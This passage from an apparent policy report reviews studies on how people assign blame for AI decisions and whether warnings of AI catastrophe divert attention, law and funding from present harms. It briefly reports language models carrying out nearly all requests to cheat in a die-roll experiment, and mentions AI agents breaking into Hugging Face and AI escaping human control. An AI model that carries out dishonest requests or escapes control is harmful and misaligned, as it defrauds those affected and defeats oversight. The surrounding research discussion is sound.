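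However, both experiments changed more than the wording. Epstein and colleagues' second story also had the AI acting independently, and Joo's Tony could make intentional decisions. Someone who believes that could reasonably conclude that the humans did less. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the AI's actions from that of the human-like language. The blame-shifting claim is mainly about misleading language, so a fair test would change the language and keep the events identical. Some AI agents now act for hours without supervision, so even an accurate description of them might shift some blame.

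People also hold AI partly responsible when it has no personality. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) compared two kinds of warning system in cars. Participants thought that an AI-powered system shared responsibility with the driver, but that a purely mechanical one did not.

More recent work suggests that blaming the AI need not help its developer. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that average blame on the AI was 49 in one condition and 68 in another, while blame on the developer did not differ significantly (78 and 82). In another comparison, mentioning a developer in the story lowered blame on the other human from 50 to 36, while blame on the AI stayed about the same. This suggests that a company might protect itself better by going unmentioned than by giving its chatbot a personality.

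Using AI can also increase the blame a person receives. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* describes an experiment in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore on blame for people who produce harmful text. British participants blamed the writer more if he had used a chatbot than if he had written the text unaided. Training the chatbot on the writer's own earlier work did not significantly change the blame, except to some extent in China.

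### Less outrage at a machine

A company may also benefit when its AI seems to have no mind. For *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies in which they told participants about a technology firm that hired almost no women. Some read that a human recruiter had given women lower scores, and others that an algorithm had. Among the 770 people analyzed in the second study, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 out of 100 when a human was responsible and 61 when an algorithm was. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, which accounted for the difference.

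A company whose algorithm discriminates against women could offer the excuse that the computer has no feelings about women, or that it has a mind of its own. Bigman and colleagues' seventh study compared these two kinds of description. Half of its 737 participants read that the algorithm was a tool that computed information, and half read that it was "just like a human being" and had developed its own tastes. The second group rated the algorithm as more prejudiced (60 versus 46), but the two groups were equally outraged (52 in both). Bigman and colleagues think two effects cancelled out. A machine with tastes looks more sexist, but people may also trust and forgive a machine that seems human.

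Those questions were about the discrimination itself. When Bigman and colleagues asked about the company, the advantage of using an algorithm was smaller. In their third study, participants rated their outrage at the firm before and after they heard about the discrimination. It rose from 11 to 60 with a human recruiter and from 24 to 65 with an algorithm. Outrage rose less with the algorithm, apparently because participants thought it less prejudiced than the recruiter. But those who read about the algorithm started out angrier with the firm for using one, and the final scores did not differ significantly. In the fourth study, participants who compared two discriminating firms judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly, at 54 against 60. A firm with an algorithm also got less praise when it hired many women.

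The fifth study comes closest to accountability in Bovens's sense. Its participants, 155 technology workers in Norway, were again less outraged by an algorithm. The difference was larger among those who said they knew more about AI, so better public understanding of AI might not help. But the algorithm made no significant difference to whether workers thought the company should apologise publicly, investigate itself and try to hire more women. People can apparently be less angry and still want the company to answer for what happened, though a study of this size could easily have missed a modest difference.

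Outrage also depended on who made the software. In the sixth study, participants who learned that the algorithm came from a firm known for treating women badly were as outraged as those who read about a human recruiter. Participants were less outraged when the programmers' firm was known for equality than when the story did not mention the programmers.

In the final study, 225 men rated the firm's legal liability for intentional discrimination at 67 if a human had done the scoring and 49 if an algorithm had. The difference is large, but participants had also read that this kind of claim requires proof of a prejudiced motive. Those who rated the firm less liable because they doubted that an algorithm had such a motive were applying the rule they had been given.

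Bigman and colleagues replicated their main result several times, including with a sample chosen to resemble the British population, but their explanation for it is less secure. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster that Bigman co-authored, reports the opposite. Across four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who committed the same discriminatory act. If people disagree this much about whether a machine can be sexist, a company can't count on using one to reduce their anger.

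### Blaming the AI for one's own choices

The participants in the studies so far were judging strangers. Managers who have to explain what their software did are judging their own conduct, so they may be more easily persuaded that the software was responsible.

Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, tested this in three studies with 1,259 people. In one study, some participants imagined consulting an AI adviser called Delphi and then splitting $10 with a stranger, keeping $8 and giving away $2. Others imagined a person named Riley doing the same. All rated the choice on a scale from −50 to 50. When Delphi had called the split ethical, participants judged themselves less harshly (−11.6) than Riley (−20.8). When Delphi had called it unethical, they judged themselves more harshly (−18.2) than Riley (−12.9).

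In another of the studies, participants imagined that a self-driving Tesla had hit a pedestrian after its owner chose the "Assertive" setting. Those who imagined owning the car thought it was more capable of sensing and deciding than those who imagined that somebody else owned it. This supports the idea that people see a mind in a machine partly because it suits them. The head of the benefits office might sincerely believe that the program made the decision, even if nobody else in the room does. However, Dong and Bocian's participants only imagined their misdeeds and had no job or reputation to lose.

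AI may also make misconduct more likely. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people to report ten die rolls, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. Others had to let a program report for them. About 75 per cent were honest when they had to write down which number the program should report for each roll, about 50 per cent when they chose examples for it to learn from, and about 15 per cent when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

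Köbis and colleagues think the dial made cheating easier because nobody had to put the lie into words. The program behind it was a simple algorithm without a name, a voice or hobbies, so an organisation does not need a human-like AI to gain this kind of deniability. A minister who tells an office to "reduce overpayments" gets much the same deniability from his officials.

But officials can refuse. In a later study, people wrote instructions in ordinary language and requested cheating from an AI no more often than from a human assistant. The human assistants carried out fewer than half of the requests to cheat as much as possible, although they were paid to comply. Language models such as GPT-4 carried out nearly all of them in the same task. Newer models may refuse more often, but an office that replaces its caseworkers with software still loses people who might have refused.

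Köbis and colleagues measured cheating but did not measure who gets blamed for it. In a different experiment, reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants were about as generous to people who had chosen to hand a decision to a chatbot as to people whose decision the chatbot had taken over by chance. Participants don't seem to have held the choice to delegate against anyone.

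### From questionnaires to courts

A difference of a few percentage points on a questionnaire may matter in a courtroom where jurors divide fault. Joo's 100-point total is less artificial there, because jurors also divide a fixed total and a victim may receive less money if they assign her part of the fault.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked mock jurors to divide fault in cases involving generative AI, then to divide it again without the AI. Suppose a juror first assigns 20 per cent to the AI, 50 to the company that deployed it and 30 to the victim. If she then moves the AI's share to the company, the company has 70 per cent and does not benefit from her having blamed the AI. If she splits that share equally, the company has 60 per cent and the victim 40. The study calls this shift of fault away from the company "blame leakage", on the assumption that a deployer should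 answer for its AI as an employer does for an employee. One participant preferred to spread the fault because "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". Even if the law stops jurors from blaming the AI, someone other than the deployer may therefore still bear some of the fault they would have assigned to it.

Judges and regulators can usually assign responsibility without deciding how much of a mind the software had. The tribunal that heard Moffatt's case against Air Canada asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, and Judge McMahon treated ChatGPT as the government's instrument. Public anger matters more in deciding whether a scandal gets an inquiry, and weaker anger might mean fewer protests and less pressure on ministers. Vignette studies can't measure that effect, because their readers learn within minutes what happened and who was involved, which took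 years to establish in Robodebt and the Dutch childcare affair.

The readers are also rarely the people harmed. In Bigman and colleagues' British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, but among women the difference was smaller and not quite statistically significant. Another problem is that Joo collected the data in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. People who now talk to chatbots every day may be readier to see a mind in them, or may be much less impressed by a chatbot with a human name like Tony.

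None of these experiments varied whether people heard a warning of catastrophe before assigning blame. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) comes fairly close, since its survey covers both loss of human control and responsibility for an AI's mistakes. But it studies the effect of human-like language, and it treats "developer or deployer" as a single party, so it cannot show whether blame moves from one to the other. Hoes and Gilardi showed people such warnings but measured worry about AI's harms, not blame. Someone who expects a superintelligence within a few years might see more of a mind in an ordinary scoring program and blame it more, but might also be angrier with the office that used it to decide who could pay the rent.

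## Do warnings of catastrophe make people worry less about present harms?

The simplest version of the distraction claim is that reading that AI may end humanity makes people care less about present harms, such as an AI wrongly stopping housing payments. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this version on 10,800 people and found no consistent evidence for it.

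### Five headlines and three questions

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments in 2024 and registered their hypotheses before each one. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 Americans; Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited all the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody participated twice.

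One group read five headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. Each headline came with a few opening lines. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times to keep the style uniform.

Participants then rated catastrophes, present harms and benefits. In Study 1 they rated AI's capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might conflate likelihood with impact, since someone could think extinction unlikely but devastating. In Study 2 they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three measures.

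The warnings did raise belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. Belief also rose by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in Study 3, but the evidence for that increase was weaker.

The same headlines had these effects on how people rated present harms:

| Measure | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
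| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below .01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | .22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | .56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | .37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | .71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | .051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | .67 |

The p-values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all 69 were false, we would expect three or four to pass the usual .05 test by chance. After the adjustment, only the rise in Study 1 is clearly distinguishable from chance.

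Present harms also remained the greater concern. In Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely to happen. They rated the two about equal in impact, which would be surprising if they were picturing human extinction.

### The result that points the other way

The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is what the distraction claim predicts. Its adjusted p-value is just above .05, and it would be unreasonable to ignore a result at .051 but believe one at .049. The drop is also plausible, because a biased hiring program may seem less important after someone reads five headlines about the end of the world.

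Study 3 did not reproduce the drop. Its unadjusted p-value of .45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.29 points, so the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. A small loss of concern is therefore possible, but one as large as Study 2 found is unlikely. However, Study 3 had no British participants, and its participants rated every harm on the list, whereas those in Study 2 rated one chosen at random. So the drop in Study 2 may have been real for some people or some harms, though chance is the simpler explanation.

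All three studies measured the effect of a few minutes' reading, but people outside the laboratory have heard such warnings for years. Longer exposure can change minds much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent after a talk and discussion at Harvard. But people who attend such events are hardly typical, and the survey did not cover present harms.

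Hoes and Gilardi's three questions do not measure how worried people are, and rating a harm as likely and serious is not quite the same as worrying about it. The questions also do not cover whom people blame, how they vote or what they want a government to do first. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants about AI policies and a petition, but their article focuses on the three ratings.

### Jobs and children come first

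Warnings of catastrophe may fail to displace other worries partly because they don't move most people much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, take the risk of extinction seriously, but they argue talking about it is a poor way to win public support. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

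Each person answered 15 questions. In each, they saw four of the messages and chose which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and which least. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well, whatever the wording. Messages about existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, they did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results they ranked fourth of the six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

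This method, like Joo's 100 points of blame, produces only relative scores. A person who found all 18 messages alarming would still have to call one the weakest each time. The study therefore shows that people rank extinction below jobs when they have to choose, but not that they are indifferent to extinction or that hearing about it makes them care less about jobs.

It also relies on what people say they would do. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Almost 43 per cent said they intended to sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3 per cent went to the website and signed one.

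Before those questions, some participants had read a made-up political statement about the economic effects of AI and automation. A pessimistic statement about lost jobs raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one about productivity and new jobs lowered it by 2.6 points. The statements were about economics rather than extinction, so the experiment didn't test warnings of catastrophe. But the small drop after the optimistic statement gives modest support to the consent claim.

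Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that concern about present harms can make people more receptive to warnings about the future. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which American conservatives and liberals reacted to a script arguing for safety rules. The researchers wanted to gain credibility by discussing familiar problems, such as jobs and harm to children, before introducing catastrophe. In July they supported the argument about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August they replaced these warnings with the story of the break-in at Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them.

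The researchers changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the break-in may not be the only cause. Still, the July result counts against the authority claim, at least for the public, because the most famous people giving the warning did not impress half of the intended audience. It also counts against defending the warnings as a way to build support for regulation, because participants in that first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

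### What the polls have recorded since 2023

If people had only a fixed amount of worry about AI, their other concerns about it would shrink as their fear of extinction grew. In April 2023, 46 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race (YouGov, 2023). The figure was 43 per cent in a YouGov survey that November. It had fallen to 37 per cent by March 2025, then rose to 43 per cent in June (YouGov, 2025).

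Other worries also grew during those three months in 2025. The share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 per cent, and the share very concerned about dependence on technology rose from 45 to 50. These are small changes for a poll with a margin of error of about 4 points. The worries all grew together, but that could also happen if the later sample happened to include more anxious people.

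Worry about jobs followed a different pattern. In August 2024, 48 per cent of American workers told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry, but by June 2025 only 31 per cent did. Fear of extinction was no higher in June 2025 than in late 2023, which counts against the idea that it had distracted people from job losses. Other polls have since found growing pessimism about jobs. The share of adults who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026, according to a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) describes growing concern among young people, including about losing work to AI.

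Fear that AI will end humanity has become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this fear rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, in which 73 per cent were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Adding this figure to YouGov's series would wrongly suggest a surge, because more people will agree that AI could threaten humanity than that it will end humanity. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found that wording changed the numbers considerably, though in all five more Americans took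 a negative view of AI than a positive one.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of people were also more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Nearly three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Fear for human survival was widespread, but the public had evidently not stopped thinking about the people in charge.

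Voters also seem willing to demand protection from both catastrophic and present harms. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, in which 84 per cent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. The question combined two claims, so the figure is hard to interpret. In the same survey, 73 per cent preferred local data centres subject to AI rules, including job protections such as retraining, and only 6 per cent preferred ones without any such rules.

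### Whose attention?

These findings may mean that worries about AI reinforce one another. Someone who learns that AI is dangerous in one way has a reason to suspect it is dangerous in others, and Swoboda and colleagues add that extinction is a broad enough risk to make people consider many ways it could happen. The rise of 0.18 in Study 1 fits this explanation, but the weaker results in Study 3 barely support it. The polls can't show that one fear caused the other, since a frightening news story could increase both. The evidence against a large loss of concern among ordinary readers is stronger than the evidence for a gain.

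The experiments may test a weaker claim than the one the critics make. Hanna and Bender complained about what regulators were paying attention to, and Nature's editors about who dominated the discussion. Either complaint could be right even if newspaper readers still care about wrongful arrests. Freire and colleagues conclude that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Hoes told the University of Zurich's news service only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

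The design of the experiments supports this second reading. Hoes and Gilardi asked every participant about present harms, which reminded them all of those harms. The parliamentary committee with one afternoon a month for technology gets no such reminder. Its members could all rate wrongly stopped benefits as likely and serious, and still spend the afternoon on superintelligence. A closer test would have half of a group of legislators or their staff read the warnings, then ask the whole group to allocate a fixed number of hearings.

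Even so, the experiments make the critics' case harder to argue. Politicians have to win votes, so if voters are as concerned about present harms as ever, critics need to explain why officials would neglect those harms. Trippenbach and colleagues offer one possible explanation. In a June 2025 survey of five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and several other problems, and elites and institutions mostly decide policy on issues the public gives low priority. This may change, since 74 per cent of the voters whom the AI Policy Institute surveyed a year later expected AI to become a more important political issue.

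## Have warnings of catastrophe drawn law and money away from present harms?

Voters who hear about extinction still seem to care about jobs and children, but legislators decide which hearings to hold and foundations decide which organisations to fund. At the end of 2023 Erich Grunewald, a researcher in AI governance, looked for signs that the warnings had distracted legislators and foundations. He complained that both sides had been asserting the answer without checking it, and disclosed that his own sympathies lay closer to the people who worry about extinction.

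### Five kinds of evidence from 2023

Grunewald considered new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and the history of environmentalism, and thought none of them conclusive alone.

Grunewald began with President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after several months of loud warnings. The order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, which suggests that the warnings had not crowded out present harms. But at the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, held days later, three of the four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to extinction. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of distraction, though he thought an international meeting had good reason to concentrate on dangers that cross borders.

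The Google searches needed more analysis because GPT-4 made people curious about AI in general in the same weeks that the warnings appeared. Searches for "algorithmic bias" might have risen even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Grunewald therefore assumed a causal model in which searches for a present harm, or for a person or organisation that campaigns about one, depend on interest in extinction, general interest in AI and unobserved influences. Interest in extinction depends on general interest in AI and unobserved influences of its own. If the unobserved influences are independent of one another, any relationship between interest in extinction and those searches that remains after allowing for general interest in AI is the effect of the warnings.

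When searches about extinction rose, interest clearly rose in two of the 14 topics, people and organisations he tested (Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software) and clearly fell in two others (copyright and "AI ethics"). He could not distinguish the effects on the other ten from zero. A one-standard-deviation increase in searches about extinction lowered interest in copyright by 0.3 standard deviations and raised interest in the League by the same amount. Both effects are fairly small, since 0.3 standard deviations is the distance between the 50th and the 62nd percentile.

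Grunewald admitted that the model was not accurate. If a famous scientist gave an interview about both extinction and bias, and listeners looked up both, the model would count the searches for extinction as a cause of the searches for bias, although the interview caused both. Many of the copyright searches also probably had nothing to do with AI, because copyright is such a broad subject.

Critics of AI companies also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the burst of warnings than before it. Grunewald then checked whether two large American foundations, Ford and MacArthur, had stopped paying for work on present harms:

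| Recipient | Funder | Grants from 2019 to 2021 | Grants in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford | $0.21m; $0.20m; $0.57m over five years | $1.33m over three years |
| Algorithmic Justice League | MacArthur | none listed | $0.50m over two years |
| AI for the People | Ford | $0.30m | none listed |
| AI for the People | MacArthur | $0.20m over two years | $0.35m over two years |
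| DAIR | Ford | $1.00m over three years | $1.10m over two years |
| DAIR | MacArthur | $1.00m over two years | none listed |

Ford's latest grant to the League was worth nearly four times as much per year as the one before. However, these funders already liked these organisations and may have settled some of the grants before the warnings spread. Later announcements also suggest that funding continued. Ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms in November 2023, and in October 2025 a group of foundations including Ford and MacArthur promised $500 million over five years. But AI became a much bigger subject after ChatGPT, and perhaps the League would have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

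Environmentalists could have had a similar dispute, because air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide while climate change has had much of the attention. One specialist thought that climate change had not been a distraction, since rich countries turned to it after bringing air pollution under control and poor countries never stopped paying attention to dirty air. Grunewald noted that the air might have improved anyway. He came to think that people should argue about how large the risks of AI are, because anyone who agreed on that would also agree on what counts as a distraction. He may be right, but committees have to decide how to spend their time before that argument is settled.

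### The committees that never mentioned it

Reports from American state governments have since provided a better test, because they show what officials discussed before any law was written. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of the committees had published reports. It compares the risks in all 18 reports with a catalogue of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 research documents.

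| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 41% | 16% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Systems that work worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |

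(The paper's text gives 13 per cent for the second row, but no whole number of reports out of 18 comes to that.)

These reports did not discuss AI escaping control, so fear of it can hardly have displaced present harms from them. The committees gave discrimination about as much attention as researchers did, and gave unequal performance far more. But they also neglected some present harms, including damage to the environment.

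The reports did discuss AI's possible benefits at length. Migineishvili and colleagues scored each report in nine areas, giving up to two points per area for how fully it discussed the benefits of AI and up to two for the risks. On government services, the reports together earned 30 of a possible 36 points for benefits and 21 for risks. On health they earned 23 for benefits and 17 for risks, and on farming no report mentioned a risk.

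Eleven of the committees had economic growth among their aims. Companies were also well represented in the discussions. New Jersey's committee said it should put underserved communities first, but 19 of the 35 outsiders who advised it came from industry and only three from civic groups. In its report, the committee urged the state to adopt generative AI quickly, arguing that "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay". This argument is the consent claim in practice, except that it relies on the promise of progress instead of fear. Vermont's committee recommended no new regulation.

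The reports are consistent with the idea that hope distracts officials more than fear does, but nobody knows what the committees would have written without the promises. Fifteen of the 18 reports also listed responsible governance as an aim, and earlier research found that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The comparison with research is also uneven, because the catalogue draws on documents chosen for listing risks, whereas the committees had to consider schools and tax revenue. State officials may have regarded superintelligence as a federal matter. Almost all the reports date from 2023 to 2025, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

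A small Swedish study found something similar in newspapers. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) sorted 74 opinion pieces about AI, published up to October 2023, by the kind of risk at the centre of the argument. Thirty-one were about concrete present risks, 11 about hypothetical or existential ones, and 32 about neither. Articles about present risks increased more after ChatGPT than articles about long-term ones. Politicians wrote 14 of the pieces, of which none was about long-term risk and nine made no argument about risk. One of the researchers had co-written an article in the sample and complained in its title that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems, so a colleague classified that article.

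### What legislators passed

The laws that pass are a more important test than what committees discuss, because the two can differ. According to Migineishvili and colleagues, American states had enacted one law on AI in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted roughly 100 more measures in 38 states in 2025. Most of these measures concern systems already in use. By late 2025, the campaign group Public Citizen counted 28 states with laws on deepfakes in elections. By the end of that year, only California and New York had passed laws aimed mainly at catastrophes.

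| Measure | Harm it mainly addresses | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (October 2023) | Both | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Colorado's AI Act (May 2024) | Present: discrimination in hiring, housing and lending | Legislators postponed it in 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Both | It takes effect in stages |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Catastrophe | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
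| Federal Take It Down Act (May 2025) | Present: sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes | Trump signed it |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | Catastrophe | Newsom signed it |
| California's SB 243 (October 2025) | Present: chatbots that act as companions | Newsom signed it |
| California's SB 7 (October 2025) | Present: software that disciplines or fires workers | Newsom vetoed it |
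| New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) | Catastrophe | Governor Hochul signed it after weakening it |

The number of laws is a poor measure of their effect, since one strong law may matter more than twenty weak ones. But the laws on catastrophic risk are not especially strong. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing disasters, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. SB 1047 would also have let the state sue a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

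Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly for a reason that critics of catastrophe talk might also have given. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, and ignored whether anyone was using them for important decisions or with sensitive data. His office pointed out that he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous month.

The following year offers a better example for the distraction claim. Newsom signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks, and two weeks later vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying entirely on software to fire people. A worker fired by an algorithm might reasonably say that California had acted against catastrophe but had not protected her. Yet Newsom gave no sign that he vetoed SB 7 because he had signed SB 53. He called SB 7 too broad, as business groups had, and signed the law on companion chatbots the same day he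 vetoed it.

The EU AI Act shows that a legislature can add rules on powerful models without dropping its rules on present uses. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, was about uses such as scoring job applicants or deciding who gets benefits. Legislators later added duties for the developers of powerful general-purpose models, with extra duties where a model might pose "systemic" risks. The rules on models began to apply in August 2025. Three months later, the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. This would delay protections against present harms while the rules on powerful models went ahead, but the Commission's reasons were late technical standards and the burden on European business. Colorado's legislators also heard a great deal about the burden on business before postponing their law.

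### One axe for both

The US government has tended to remove protections against catastrophe and protections against present harms together. Biden's executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It also included measures on privacy, discrimination and job disruption, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office.

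His administration then tried to override state laws, again without distinguishing between harms. In 2025 it backed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, under which states that disobeyed would have lost federal money. The ban would have covered laws on biased hiring software as well as laws on runaway models. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Later that year the administration's AI Action Plan proposed considering a state's "AI climate" when awarding funds (AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*), and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* describes a further proposal to override state laws, which Congress had not enacted by July.

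The officials behind these proposals justified them by citing innovation and competition with China. None argued that bias was trivial compared with extinction. When a government cites growth as its reason for removing protections against both dangers, its decision is poor evidence that concern about one displaces concern about the other.

Nature's editors could reply that the AI race depends on talk of an all-powerful machine, because nobody would race to build ordinary software. But optimists can spread such talk as easily as people who warn of catastrophe, and some of the people who issue the warnings have also asked governments to slow the race.

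### Summits and new nameplates

Official attention to AI catastrophe peaked at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, added innovation and inclusivity to its themes. The third, in Paris in February 2025, no longer had "safety" in its title, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity. Its declaration was about inclusive and sustainable AI, including AI's effects on work and the environment, though the United States and Britain declined to sign it. India called its summit in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit. If warnings of catastrophe did dominate international diplomacy on AI at Bletchley, they had stopped doing so within about fifteen months.

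The institutes that governments founded at the time of Bletchley lasted longer but changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government announced that it would focus on the most serious risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This is some of the best evidence that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms, because a public body with money and expertise explicitly put bias outside its main work in favour of graver dangers. But the same announcement gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse, covering fraud and images of child abuse, which are also present harms. Whether bias received less attention overall also depends on how much the institute had been doing about it before, and whether another regulator took it on.

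The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. A few months earlier, WIRED had reported that new instructions to the scientists who worked with it dropped both "AI safety" and "AI fairness".

### What companies asked for

The nearest thing to evidence for the authority claim comes from Europe. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Commission in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves, and that some of the changes it wanted appeared in later drafts of the AI Act. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that AI might do great harm and proposed licences for the most powerful models.

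This looks like the preference that critics describe, for strict rules on future models and light ones on current products. But the order of events counts against the authority claim. OpenAI lobbied the Commission before ChatGPT existed and before the warnings became famous. It argued that its product was not especially dangerous, and that approach seems to have worked well.

Companies have also fought laws meant to prevent catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend against politicians it considered hostile to AI. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. Spending on this scale suggests that warnings of catastrophe do not reliably produce laws that suit the industry.

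In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted work, arguing that China would otherwise win the AI race. Artists and publishers regard such training as a present harm, so in this case the company used talk about AI's future to seek relief from a present duty.

Anthropic, which warns about catastrophe more than its rivals, fits the authority claim better. It endorsed SB 53, which requires large developers to do much of what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. But it also opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would have spared it many duties. The Center for AI Safety has accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, but those bills were meant to prevent catastrophe, so the accusation, even if true, does not show that Anthropic escaped duties for its current products.

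Money has influenced policy in a less visible way. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophe, was funding an organisation that paid the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. That December, Politico reported that researchers at RAND, a policy institute that had received more than $15 million from the foundation that year, had helped draft Biden's order.

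An overworked senator who gets a free adviser will probably take up some of that adviser's concerns, and a group that represents benefit claimants can seldom afford to lend her one. This is a good reason to disclose who pays for such staff, but it is weaker evidence that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms, because the order RAND worked on is the same one Grunewald cited for the space it gave to bias, privacy and jobs. The reports give no example of a hearing or clause on present harms that was dropped because of a funded adviser. They also concern a philanthropist's influence, which overlaps with a company's but is not the same.

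### The White House Accord

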